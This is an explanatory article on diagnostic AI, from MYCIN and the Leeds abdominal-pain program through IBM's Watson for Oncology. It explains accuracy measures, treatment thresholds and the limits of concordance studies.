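# Diagnostic AI from IBM's Watson to today, and whether machines should make life-and-death medical decisions

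## What a diagnostic system does and how its accuracy is measured

Diagnostic artificial intelligence is software that uses information about a patient, such as symptoms, blood results or a scan, to estimate what is wrong or recommend what to do. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s. The programs of the 1970s used hand-written rules or tables of probabilities. In the 2010s IBM sold hospitals a program that gave advice on cancer, named after Watson, its quiz-playing computer. More recent software includes programs that analyze eye photographs and mammograms, alarms for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language.

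Most such software advises a doctor, who then decides. In a few places the output takes effect without a doctor looking at the case. A missed diagnosis or a wrong drug can kill, so people disagree sharply about how much the software should decide on its own. The disagreement is partly moral and legal, but it also comes from imprecise claims. "The program beat the doctors" may refer to ten written case summaries or to thousands of patients in a working hospital, and to a diagnosis, a forecast or a prescription.

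### Four steps in care

Suppose a man arrives at a hospital with severe abdominal pain. The doctor diagnoses probable appendicitis, predicts that the appendix may burst if left untreated, and chooses to have it removed tonight. A surgeon then performs the operation. Experienced doctors combine these steps, but each can be assigned to a machine without the others.

Some software only diagnoses. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, a paper on European data-protection law, gives the example of an image tool that classifies a skin lesion as benign or malignant and leaves everything after that to the doctor. The same paper mentions tools that help select therapy for a breast cancer that has already been diagnosed. Prediction is a separate task, and *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* lists one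 reporting guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy and another for models that forecast, for example, how a lesion will behave. Other devices carry out treatment. An infusion pump delivers a drug at the rate a nurse has set, but it does not assess whether the drug is appropriate.

A patient therefore learns little from hearing that a system is "autonomous" unless they also know which step it performs. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, criticizes single autonomy labels for this reason. It recommends reporting separately what the machine senses and does, what it recommends, how far it proceeds without supervision, and who can override it.

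### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means handing a decision, or a defined part of it, to a machine. Decision support is software that advises a clinician, who makes the decision. An autonomous system is software whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case. Systems can fall well between these two, and medical billing provides a usable scale for placing them.

The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, sorts medical software into three classes for the codes that American insurers use to track and pay for services. Assistive software draws a doctor's attention to something and offers no score or conclusion. Augmentative software computes a new, clinically useful number for a doctor to interpret. Autonomous software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion with no doctor involved at the time. *Developing current procedural terminology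 codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of each: computer-aided detection on scans, an estimate of blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan, and an eye examination for diabetic damage.

The association divides the autonomous class into three levels. At Level I the software recommends a diagnosis or a treatment, and a doctor must accept or reject it. At Level II the doctor gets a reasonable opportunity to stop the software before it acts, for instance through an alert. At Level III the software starts treatment and continues unless a doctor steps in; doctors still review how it performs, typically over many interventions.

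Level I software does nothing until a doctor agrees, so it is decision support in the ordinary sense, whatever the billing code calls it. Level II is harder to classify, because a doctor with a few seconds and no independent view of the patient has little real power to veto the software. The scale now matters in practice. According to the American Medical Association's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*, the code set had one AI-classified code in 2021, and the panel has now accepted 43 across the three classes, including some for insulin dosing.

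### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers measure the software's accuracy by comparing its answers with a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct. This standard is often less reliable than the accuracy percentages suggest. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a review of software that reads heart tracings, included studies that checked the software against ultrasound or angiography. It also included studies that used a clinician's reading of a heart tracing, the same kind of recording the software works from. A high score against a clinician's reading shows that the software reads tracings as clinicians do, but both could be wrong.

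The size of the error in a label is sometimes known. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review about inflammation at the roots of teeth, cites a label that picked up only 27% of the disease visible in tissue under a microscope. Software that matched such a label perfectly would be reported as finding 100% of the disease, yet it would miss 73 of every 100 diseased teeth. The review adds that a study can satisfy every item in the usual reporting guidelines and still rely on a label this inaccurate.

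With a sound reference standard, researchers can measure a test's accuracy by counting its correct and incorrect results. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. The likelihood that a patient with a positive result is ill is a separate measure, called the positive predictive value. It is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it depends on how common the disease is.

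Take 10,000 people, of whom 1% are ill, and a test with sensitivity and specificity both 90%.

| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Cleared | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test flags 1,080 people and 90 of them are ill, so the positive predictive value is 90/1,080, or about 8%. Eleven of every twelve alarms are false. This is because the illness is rare, not because the test is faulty. Healthy people outnumber ill people 99 to 1, so the 10% of healthy people flagged in error far outnumber the 90% of ill people flagged correctly. In a specialist clinic where 20% of 10,000 patients are ill, the same test would flag 1,800 ill people and 800 healthy ones, and the predictive value would be 69%.

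"Accuracy", the share of all answers that are right, is an even worse guide. The test in the table is right 90% of the time. A program that cleared everybody without looking would be right 99% of the time but would miss everyone who was sick. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of software that listens for childhood lung disease, recommends that researchers publish the whole table. Many of the studies it covered did not report enough figures to reconstruct one.

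The figures in the table also depend on a decision threshold that somebody chooses. Most systems compute a score or a probability, and the threshold is the estimated probability above which the system or the doctor acts. Lowering it makes the software flag more sick people and more healthy people, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Each published pair of figures applies to only one threshold, and *TRIAGE*, a review of how researchers assess medical AI, finds that papers on diagnostic AI often don't explain how the threshold was chosen.

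### When the probability is high enough to act

Where should the threshold sit? The physicians Pauker and Kassirer gave the standard answer in 1975, as *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts. Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treatment or no treatment, disease or no disease, makes four possible outcomes, and each gets a utility, a number for how good it is:

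- U₁: treated and ill
- U₂: treated and healthy
- U₃: untreated and ill
- U₄: untreated and healthy

*The threshold model revisited* writes the expected utility of each choice as follows:

Treat: pU₁ + (1 − p)U₂

Do not treat: pU₃ + (1 − p)U₄

Treatment is the better choice when its expected utility is larger, which rearranges to p(U₁ − U₃) > (1 − p)(U₄ − U₂). Now U₁ − U₃ is what an ill person gains from treatment; call it B, for benefit. And U₄ − U₂ is what a healthy person loses by it; call that H, for harm. So the doctor should treat when pB > (1 − p)H, that is, when

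p > H / (H + B).

This matches what doctors do by instinct. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable because delay can kill, with a suspicious spot on the lung, where doctors want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy.

For example, a hypothetical drug might prevent 21 deaths for every 100 ill people who take it, but cause one death for every 100 people who take it, ill or healthy. In deaths per hundred, B is 21 − 1 = 20 and H is 1, so the threshold is 1/21, just under 5%. A person flagged in the screening example has an 8% chance of being ill, so she should take the drug.

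Suppose the drug also leaves 8 of every 100 people who take it deaf. Somebody who thinks deafness is a quarter as bad as death must add 2 to H and subtract 2 from B. The threshold becomes 3/21, about 14%, and the same woman with the same test result should no longer be treated. Somebody who thinks deafness is a fiftieth as bad as death gets a threshold between 5% and 6%, and would treat her. These two people agree about every fact, but H and B are value judgements, which can't be derived from accuracy figures. A better test would end their disagreement only if it moved her probability above or below both thresholds.

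The formula leaves out further testing, which doctors use constantly. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a later version of the model with a lower "test threshold". Below it the doctor does nothing, and in a band above it she investigates further before treating. If its errors were independent, a second test as good as the one in the table would flag 81 of the 90 ill people and 99 of the 990 healthy ones. That would raise the probability of illness from 8% to 45%, well above either threshold for the invented drug.

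### Kinds of evidence and the first programs

Agreement with doctors is weak evidence that a medical program works. It is usually measured by concordance, the share of cases in which the program's recommendation matches that of a group of doctors. Studies of IBM's Watson for Oncology later relied on this measure. A program's concordance rises when it repeats the doctors' mistakes and falls when it is right and they are wrong.

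A similar but more careful test made MYCIN well known. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built the program at Stanford in the 1970s to advise on antibiotics. It had about 500 rules, according to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*. The doctor answered a series of questions and got back a ranked list of likely bacteria, with reasons and a course of drugs. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) took ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records and had eight outside specialists rate prescriptions from MYCIN and from Stanford physicians. The specialists did not know that any of the prescriptions came from a computer. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five members of the Stanford faculty. Such a score depends a good deal on who rates the prescriptions, because the specialists also disagreed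 with one another. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin, as MYCIN had, while four others wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable. No patient in the study received MYCIN's treatment.

Accuracy on past cases is better evidence, if the correct diagnosis comes from a laboratory test or an operation rather than from opinion. INTERNIST-I, a program for all of internal medicine, compared a patient's findings with stored profiles of diseases and chose a diagnosis once its score was far enough above the others. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-I, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant*, tested it on published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. Of 43 confirmed major diagnoses, the program got 25 right, the hospital's own clinicians 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases in print 35. The program's result was respectable,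 but the choice of cases favored it. The team reviewed 42 cases and kept only the 19 for which INTERNIST-I already had a profile of every major diagnosis, although a hospital would have to diagnose the other 23 patients too.

Live use is a harder test of accuracy because the system must diagnose patients as they arrive. The surgeon F. T. de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds ran an early test of this kind in 1971 and published the result in 1972. Their program for acute abdominal pain combined the frequencies of each symptom in each disease using Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. They ran it on 304 emergency patients and kept its output from the doctors. The program's leading diagnosis was correct in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see the patient.

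An accurate program may not help patients if doctors ignore it or the right diagnosis comes too late. The strongest evidence is therefore patient outcomes in a randomised trial, where chance decides who gets the software and the groups have no other systematic difference. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) came close to this for the Leeds program, following 16,737 patients in eight hospitals before and after the computers arrived. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after, and the share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had already burst fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.34).

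The study compared two periods and did not randomise patients between them, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the computer. Some of it clearly did not, because doctors who only filled in a structured form, with no computer, also improved, from 45.7% to 56.7%. With the computer added, their accuracy reached 64.8%. The program's own accuracy was 68.2%, well below the 91.8% of the original trial. Adams and colleagues point out that more junior doctors were now examining the patients, and the doctors had also skipped the computer in cases they thought obvious. The gain in an earlier follow-up is harder to attribute to the form. *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975) reported that doctors' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% while they were getting the program's feedback and fell back once the feedback stopped.

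None of these programs came into wide routine use. Doctors never used MYCIN to treat patients because of legal worries and the 30 minutes it took to enter a patient's data, according to *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*. Miller and colleagues themselves called INTERNIST-I a research tool. It could not follow an illness over time, and it often attributed a symptom to the wrong disease. Nearly all the doctors surveyed in Leeds and its partner hospitals wanted the program made more widely available, but 30% said it took too long when they were busy.

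Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, found few if any programs working as consultants to physicians, and thought the problem was more fundamental than slow computers. Rules that worked well in a small program interfered with one another as it grew. Programs that matched symptoms to disease profiles could not handle two diseases that altered each other's symptoms, or explain to the doctor how they reached an answer. The same rule-based methods had done well at finding faults in telephone lines, where missing a fault does much less harm.

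## How Watson for Oncology was built and how it ranked treatments

Experts had to write every rule in MYCIN and every disease profile in INTERNIST-I by hand. IBM's Watson computer instead took its answers from ordinary text, such as encyclopedias, dictionaries and news articles. On January 14, 2011, it beat two human champions at the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* in a match that aired a month later. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls almost four years of intensive work before the win.

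IBM later sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, which ranked treatments for cancer patients. It shared the quiz machine's name and could search medical text, but its recommendations came from the preferences of doctors at one New York hospital.

### DeepQA, the method behind the quiz win

A *Jeopardy!* contestant who buzzes in wins money for a right answer and loses money for a wrong one. IBM's machine therefore had about three seconds to find an answer and estimate how likely it was to be right. The team wanted it to answer roughly 70% of the questions and get more than 80% of those right. An older IBM program, adapted to the game in four weeks, had got 13% of all clues right. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes its replacement, DeepQA, which works in four stages.

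The software first parses a clue's grammar and looks for a word that shows what type of thing the answer is. In the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974" (answer: Richard Nixon), "he" shows only that the answer is a man. The phrase "this maneuver" in a chess clue narrows the search much further. The team found 2,500 explicit answer types in a sample of 20,000 clues. The 200 most common types covered less than half of the sample, so special rules for popular types would not have been enough.

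In the second stage, the software searches its stored text and databases and extracts several hundred candidate answers, most of them wrong. Including the right answer matters more at this stage than excluding wrong ones, because later stages can't recover an answer that the search missed. For about 85% of clues, the right answer was among the top 250 candidates. A quick filter then selects about 100 candidates for closer examination.

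In the third stage, the software gathers evidence for each candidate. It searches again with the candidate added to the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rate the passages it finds. One passage it retrieves for the Nixon clue is "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon almost equally, since both names are in the sentence. A scorer that compares the grammar gives Nixon a higher score, because he is the one receiving the pardon. Other scorers check dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and the date check eliminated Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

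The last stage merges and ranks the candidates. The software pools the scores of candidates that are the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A statistical model then combines all the scores for each candidate into one confidence figure. The team trained this model on the system's results for questions with known answers to determine how much each score should count, with separate models for different kinds of question.

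Reliable confidence figures can help a system as much as extra knowledge. Ferrucci and colleagues imagine two systems that would each get 40% right if they answered every question. If one could perfectly identify its correct answers, it could answer only the half of the questions it was surest of and be right 80% of the time. The other, with meaningless confidence figures, would still be right only 40% of the time however few questions it answered. By 2010 Watson was answering 70% of clues and getting about 85% of them right. Ken Jennings, the quiz's most successful champion, had averaged 92% correct on the 62% of clues he won the chance to answer.

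The confidence needed to ring in is a decision threshold like the one for treatment. On an ordinary clue, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so H equals B. Ignoring the other contestants, ringing in therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. The rules of the game set those gains and losses, but they don't help estimate the harm of giving a patient the wrong drug.

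### From quiz clues to patients

DeepQA could move to a new subject, but it needed new training. The clearest early figures come from a test outside medicine, on questions from TREC, a long-running American research competition. In 2010 the *Jeopardy!* system answered 51% of these questions correctly before adaptation. After the team added components for the new task and retrained the ranking model, it answered 67% correctly.

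IBM's paper on health care, *Watson* (2013), proposed a decision-support system that would show doctors many possible explanations, give the evidence for each, and identify missing information. The developers wanted the program to be able, for example, to offer an answer with 30% confidence and name the laboratory tests that would let it give a better one, according to IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School*.

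The medical material included questions from Doctor's Dilemma, a quiz competition run by the American College of Physicians. Slides posted by NIST, the American standards agency, mention 5,000 of them. In one, contestants must name the syndrome marked by joint pain, abdominal pain, a raised purple rash and signs of kidney inflammation in the urine. The answer is Henoch-Schönlein purpura, an inflammation of small blood vessels. Like a *Jeopardy!* clue, the question gives a short description with one right answer, which probably appears in a textbook beside similar wording.

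Patient cases are harder, because the important facts are scattered through a long description and no single document contains the answer. *WatsonPaths* (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system built on top of Watson for such cases. One example is a 32-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes, worsening kidney failure, and low hemoglobin but normal-looking red cells. The system extracts these facts and makes each one a point in a graph. It then sends Watson short questions, such as what type 1 diabetes causes, and adds the answers as new points. The initial strength of each link between points is Watson's confidence in that answer.

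This woman's graph combines two lines of reasoning. Low hemoglobin indicates anemia, and failing kidneys produce too little erythropoietin, a hormone the body needs to make red blood cells. A probability calculation over the whole graph assigns a final confidence to each possible answer, and the best-supported explanation is a shortage of erythropoietin.

Lally and colleagues tested the system on 500 multiple-choice questions from medical exam preparation material. They compared it with a simple text search and with the medical version of Watson, which received each case as one long question.

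| Correct answers | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Text search | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Medical Watson | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would have scored about 20%. Breaking the case into parts clearly helped, and Lally and colleagues think one reason is that irrelevant details had been diluting Watson's scores. But even the better system got more than half the questions wrong. The test was also easier than diagnosing patients in a clinic in one important way, because every question came with about five possible answers, exactly one of them correct, while a doctor has to think of the possibilities first.

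### A diagnostician in the press, a treatment adviser in hospitals

By then the public had been hearing about Watson as a diagnostic tool for years. Popular Science's *IBM's Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions to Making Medical Diagnoses* (2011) described a demonstration in which Watson received clues that included blurred vision, a family history of arthritis and a home in Connecticut. As the clues came in, its leading diagnosis changed from uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, to Behçet's disease and finally to Lyme disease, with 73% confidence. A news item in CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, asked whether patients should trust a supercomputer or an experienced clinician. Next Avenue's *Could a Computer Be Better Than Your Doctor?* recalled television advertisements with Serena Williams and Bob Dylan, and cited a test on "1,000 cancer diagnoses", although Watson had produced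 recommendations in that test, not diagnoses.

Watson for Oncology ranked treatments for cancer but did not diagnose it. The ranking relied on details of the tumour that doctors have only after diagnosis. A doctor always chose the treatment, so the product was decision support. IBM sold separate products for analyzing genetic data (Watson for Genomics) and for matching patients to clinical trials.

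In 2017, the health-news site STAT found that hospitals with few specialists relied more heavily on Watson's advice, while others treated the system as a research assistant. Scientific American republished the investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida, reporters watched doctors discuss a 73-year-old with lung cancer. Watson recommended a chemotherapy the doctors had already chosen. One of them said the accompanying articles made him more confident in the choice, but he learned nothing new from the system.

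### Training by Memorial Sloan Kettering

IBM developed the product with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, beginning with the most common type of lung cancer. InformationWeek's *IBM Watson Finally Graduates Medical School* reports that the lung specialist Mark Kris helped write training cases, each built around 14 to 20 items of information about a patient. Keikes, Medlock and colleagues (2018), in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, had to enter at least 13 items to get advice on chemotherapy after colon-cancer surgery. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) reports that the breast-cancer module had 270 possible attributes, including family history, other illnesses, hormone status, genetic results, earlier treatment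 and how well the major organs worked. The system used only the attributes relevant to each patient.

The system learned from its training cases which treatments suited which patients. Suwanvecho and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, call these cases the system's "ground truth". Its reference standard was the judgement of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors.

STAT's reporters sat in on a session about bladder cancer with five IBM engineers and three cancer specialists. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when the cancer had survived six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation specialist, Marisa Kollmeier, pointed out that there was no good evidence for rating either treatment above the other, but the product required a rating, so the doctors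 supplied one. In later sessions the group would add cases of real patients from the hospital to reinforce the training.

Such a system can still be useful to a doctor in a small town, who may see a rare cancer once in several years. The judgement of someone who has treated hundreds of cases is worth having even if no trial supports it. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, defended the hospital's influence on these grounds and called it "a very unapologetic bias". But users needed to know whose judgement they were getting, and some did not. The head of chest cancer care at Jupiter told patients that Watson was like a "worldwide consultation".

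The sources disagree about how far published guidelines shaped the ranking. Keikes and colleagues describe software that selects treatments from guidelines and refines the selection through Memorial Sloan Kettering's training. STAT found that the recommendations came entirely from the training, and that the system separately searched the literature for supporting articles. STAT's account is probably more accurate, since its reporters had watched the training and interviewed the trainers, and it fits what Suwanvecho and colleagues write about the training cases. Suwanvecho and colleagues also write that the product "incorporates" guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an American alliance of cancer centers, but they describe the guidelines being used only as searchable evidence and as links beside the treatment options.

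The system's recommendations can't show which account is right. The trainers followed the evidence where it existed, so the ranking would often agree with American guidelines under either one. Keikes and colleagues ran 190 invented colon-cancer patients through the system, and it never proposed chemotherapy that those guidelines ruled out. They also complained that IBM had not published the system's internal workings, so outsiders could test its recommendations but could not check how it produced them.

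### From one patient's record to a ranked list

Suwanvecho and colleagues report on patients at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok. One had stage IIB breast cancer, which means the tumour is large or has reached nearby lymph nodes but has not spread to distant organs. This patient's tumour was large.

A nurse typed the details from the patient's record into Watson, and a cancer specialist checked the entries. Watson then sorted possible treatments into "recommended" (green), "for consideration" (yellow) and "not recommended" (red). IBM counted the first two categories as acceptable. Each option could come with links to guidelines and to studies that matched the patient.

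For this patient, the green option was a long course of treatment that started with two chemotherapy drugs, doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide, followed by a third, paclitaxel. The patient would then receive letrozole, which lowers the body's estrogen, and radiation. In ordinary use, the doctor would have compared this plan with the yellow options and considered the patient's wishes before deciding.

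In this case the doctor had prescribed exemestane, another drug that lowers estrogen, and no radiation, without seeing Watson's list. A panel of the hospital's cancer specialists later compared the two plans without knowing which was which. They accepted Watson's plan and rejected the doctor's because a tumour of that size needed chemotherapy. This does not clearly show that Watson chose better, because the study did not collect the doctors' reasons. The patient may have refused chemotherapy, in which case the doctor could not have used Watson's plan.

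### Outcomes, untidy records and updates

Watson for Oncology was trained on which treatments Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors preferred, not on whether earlier patients had lived or died. STAT states this directly, and the description of the training cases by Suwanvecho and colleagues, who included IBM staff, suggests the same. If a green option turned out to shorten lives, its ranking would not change until someone changed the training.

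Learning from outcomes would also have required far more data. Lynda Chin, who led a separate attempt to build a cancer adviser with Watson at MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, told STAT that even 10,000 lung-cancer patients is not a very big number, because the aim is to find small groups who respond differently to a drug. The hospital spent more than three years and $60 million on the project before abandoning it.

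The evidence that Watson for Oncology couldn't cope with untidy medical records is weaker, because the reported problems come from other Watson projects. The NIST slides describe the difficulties of such records, including notes full of copied passages, misspellings and inconsistent abbreviations, and problem lists that contradict themselves because doctors add entries and rarely delete any. WatsonPaths, a research system, had trouble even with the tidy prose of exam questions. It found 65% of the items that medical students had marked as relevant, and 71% of the items it picked out were right. Chin's team spent countless hours trying to get Watson to read real records, but that project was not Watson for Oncology, as IBM pointed out to STAT.

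IBM said Watson for Oncology could extract and summarize substantial text from patient records, though a clinician had to verify the result. In practice, people often did this extraction by hand. Nurses typed in the data in Bangkok and at Jupiter, and the Dutch team copied its invented cases into a form, which took ten minutes for the first patient and about a minute and a half after twenty patients. The product therefore didn't save these sites the labor of entering data, but this evidence doesn't establish how often it made errors when it read records itself.

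Newer software seems to do this job much better. *Expertise Is What We Want* (2025) tested a system built on a large language model, which extracted 12,532 facts relevant to treatment for 100 patients with breast or colon cancer. A clinician changed 2.1% of them, and 1.3% were real errors. The true error rate could be higher, since the clinician may have missed some mistakes. In one of the errors found, the system had recorded a 56-year-old as over 65, which can change the treatment.

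The product could not update itself when guidelines changed. Kris, its lead trainer, told STAT that it had "been a struggle to update". He said the recommended treatment for every patient with metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within one week after a single conference presentation, but Watson needed new literature and new training cases before its advice could change. Keikes and colleagues had mentioned the automatic use of new evidence as one of the system's main attractions, but only as a potential capability. In Bangkok, the panel rejected both Watson's plan and the hospital's own plan for one patient with rectal cancer because they were out of date.

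## What the studies of Watson for Oncology showed, and how it ended

IBM's main evidence for Watson for Oncology was how often the system's treatment recommendations matched those of cancer specialists. The rate of agreement ranged from under a quarter of cases to more than 90%. The best-known figure, 93%, came from Manipal Hospital in Bengaluru, India.

### The Manipal study

*Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared Watson with the hospital's tumour board, a group of 12 to 15 cancer specialists who meet weekly to agree on treatments. The study covered 638 breast cancers from 2014 to 2016. A case counted as agreement if the board's treatment was among Watson's green ("recommended") or yellow ("for consideration") options. Four of the eleven authors worked for IBM or had retired from it. Another author, Edward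 Shortliffe, had built MYCIN four decades earlier.

Watson matched 73% of the board's original decisions, according to IBM's own account. The board then reviewed the cases where it had disagreed with Watson again, without knowing what Watson had recommended. This time its choices matched Watson's in about three-quarters of those cases, which brought overall agreement to 93%.

The second review was justified because Watson was answering in 2016, with drugs and guidelines that the board could not have used in 2014. But the board reconsidered only the disagreements, as the health-informatics researcher Enrico Coiera (2018) points out in *Journal Review*. It might also have changed its mind about some of the patients on whom it had originally agreed with Watson, but the study had no way to detect this, so the agreement rate could not fall. If the board had moved away from Watson in a tenth of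 those original agreements, for example, the final figure would have been about 86%. The 93% is best read as an upper limit, and Coiera trusts only the 73%.

The figures for advanced cancer are also easy to misread. An early version of the study, presented at a conference in December 2016, reported overall agreement of 90%. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* gives this figure alongside agreement of nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread to distant organs and 45% for those that had. These figures can't all come from the same comparison, because the overall rate would have to fall between 45% and 80%. According to The Hospitalist, the first subgroup was 514 patients, and Watson matched the board's original decisions for 79% of them. If it matched 45% of the other 124 patients, overall agreement was 72%, so the subgroup figures evidently come from the same comparison as the 73%. After the second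 review, agreement was above 80% at every stage of the disease, according to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a 2023 review of the field by Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues.

Counting the yellow options also raised the score. Coiera calculates that the board's original choice was among Watson's green options in only 46% of cases. He also notes that the paper does not give the length of the yellow list. A program that listed ten plausible treatments would usually include the board's choice but would not help a doctor much in choosing among them.

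At Manipal, two senior trainees read each record and entered the details Watson needed, and nobody checked whether they would have coded the same patient the same way. Coiera suggests the trainees may have done the harder part of the work. The study also left out four rarer types of breast cancer because Watson had not been trained on them.

### Results from other hospitals

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled eight studies of 1,807 patients in India, China and South Korea, and found that Watson's treatment options matched doctors' choices for 81.5% of patients. With a ninth study added and only green ("recommended") options counted, agreement fell to 52.7% of 2,463 patients.

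The higher pooled figure has the same problem as the Manipal study, which supplied more than a third of the patients. Zhou and colleagues report agreement in 89% of 890 breast cancers from three studies. The two smaller studies had 252 patients between them, so Manipal's rate must have been at least 85% to reach that total. Zhou and colleagues must therefore have used the rate after the second review. Using the original 73% would lower the overall pooled figure by about seven percentage points.

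An average also hides how much the results varied, even within one country. The figures below are from the review by Oehring and colleagues and two Chinese studies: Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, on stomach cancer; and Aikemu and colleagues (2021), *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*.

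| Country | Cancer | Patients | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Colon and rectum | 250 | 91% |
| China | Lung | 149 | 65.8% |
| China | Stomach | 235 | 54.5% |
| South Korea | Colon and rectum | 69 | 87% |
| South Korea | Colon | 656 | 48.9% |

The rates are not strictly comparable. The 48.9% appears to count green options only, because Zhou and colleagues had no separate count of yellow ones for that study. IBM also kept releasing new versions of the software, and many studies did not record which one they used.

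Much of the disagreement came from differences in local practice. In the stomach-cancer study, 55 patients received S-1 with oxaliplatin, a drug combination that is common in China but that Watson did not offer. Including it would have raised agreement from 54.5% to 77.9%. In the lung-cancer study, adding two drugs used in China to Watson's options would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%. Zhou and colleagues also describe Chinese patients who went without trastuzumab, a breast-cancer drug that Watson recommended, because it was too expensive.

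Other disagreements arose because Watson lacked information about the patient. One patient in the Chinese lung-cancer study also had active tuberculosis. The standard chemotherapy and radiation that Watson recommended could have let the infection spread and quickly killed the patient, so the doctors treated the tuberculosis first. In a Korean breast-cancer study (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2018, *Gene expression assay and Watson for Oncology for optimization of treatment*), Watson matched the doctors in only 23.2% of cases when it did not have the result of a genetic test on the tumour. Without it, Watson could not identify the patients who didn't need chemotherapy.

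Rigshospitalet, Denmark's leading hospital, tested Watson on 31 invented patients in 2017. About 30% of the recommendations matched Danish practice, a similar share came close, and another 30% were completely different. One of the doctors considered the advice in this last group seriously flawed. The Danish specialists thought Watson gave too much weight to American studies, including some that European doctors disregard. The specialists had more confidence in Nordic research, which can use cancer registries covering whole populations.

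The Bangkok study by Suwanvecho and colleagues, some of whom worked at IBM, is more informative than any of these because its panel compared Watson's green option with the doctor's choice whenever the two differed. The two treatments were identical or equally acceptable in 187 of 313 pairs. The panel rejected only Watson's option in 47 pairs, only the doctor's in 19, and both in 28.

Watson's plan was therefore unacceptable in 24% of pairs and the doctor's in 15%. The gap was widest in lung cancer, where the panel rejected Watson's plan alone 19 times and the doctor's alone 4 times. But "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practices, which gave its doctors an advantage. The study left out patients for whom Watson proposed treatments unavailable in Thailand, which helped Watson. When both plans were acceptable but the panel preferred one, it chose Watson's 18 times and the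 doctor's 14 times.

### Agreement as evidence

IBM wrote in its publicity that Watson "agrees" with expert physicians in the vast majority of cases. The Danish trial prompted a more basic objection to using agreement as evidence.

A concordance rate measures how often a program and a tumour board agree on treatment. They may agree because both chose the best treatment available, which only confirms what the doctors already knew, or because both overlooked a better one, which makes the doctors more confident in a mistake. When they disagree, the program may have found something better or proposed something harmful, and the rate counts both in the same way. A program that improved on its doctors would have to disagree with them some of the time, so the rate can't show an improvement. When agreement is low, researchers have to follow the patients to find out who is wrong, because the rate can't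 show that either.

The Danish disagreement was partly about which trials deserve trust, and Watson did not show users how it weighed one study against another. The doctors may well have been right about the American studies, but the 30% match did not establish that.

Supporters of measuring concordance can accept most of this. The Hospitalist quotes researchers, some affiliated with IBM, who compared Watson with doctors on complex breast cancers. They wrote that when the two disagree, one treatment is not necessarily right and the other wrong, and that a program may still be useful for the evidence it shows the doctor. A concordance study also puts no patient at risk, because it compares past decisions. It can cheaply identify a program that often contradicts specialists on routine cases and would be too dangerous to try on patients. Coiera calls such a study a technical checkpoint on the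 way to a clinical trial.

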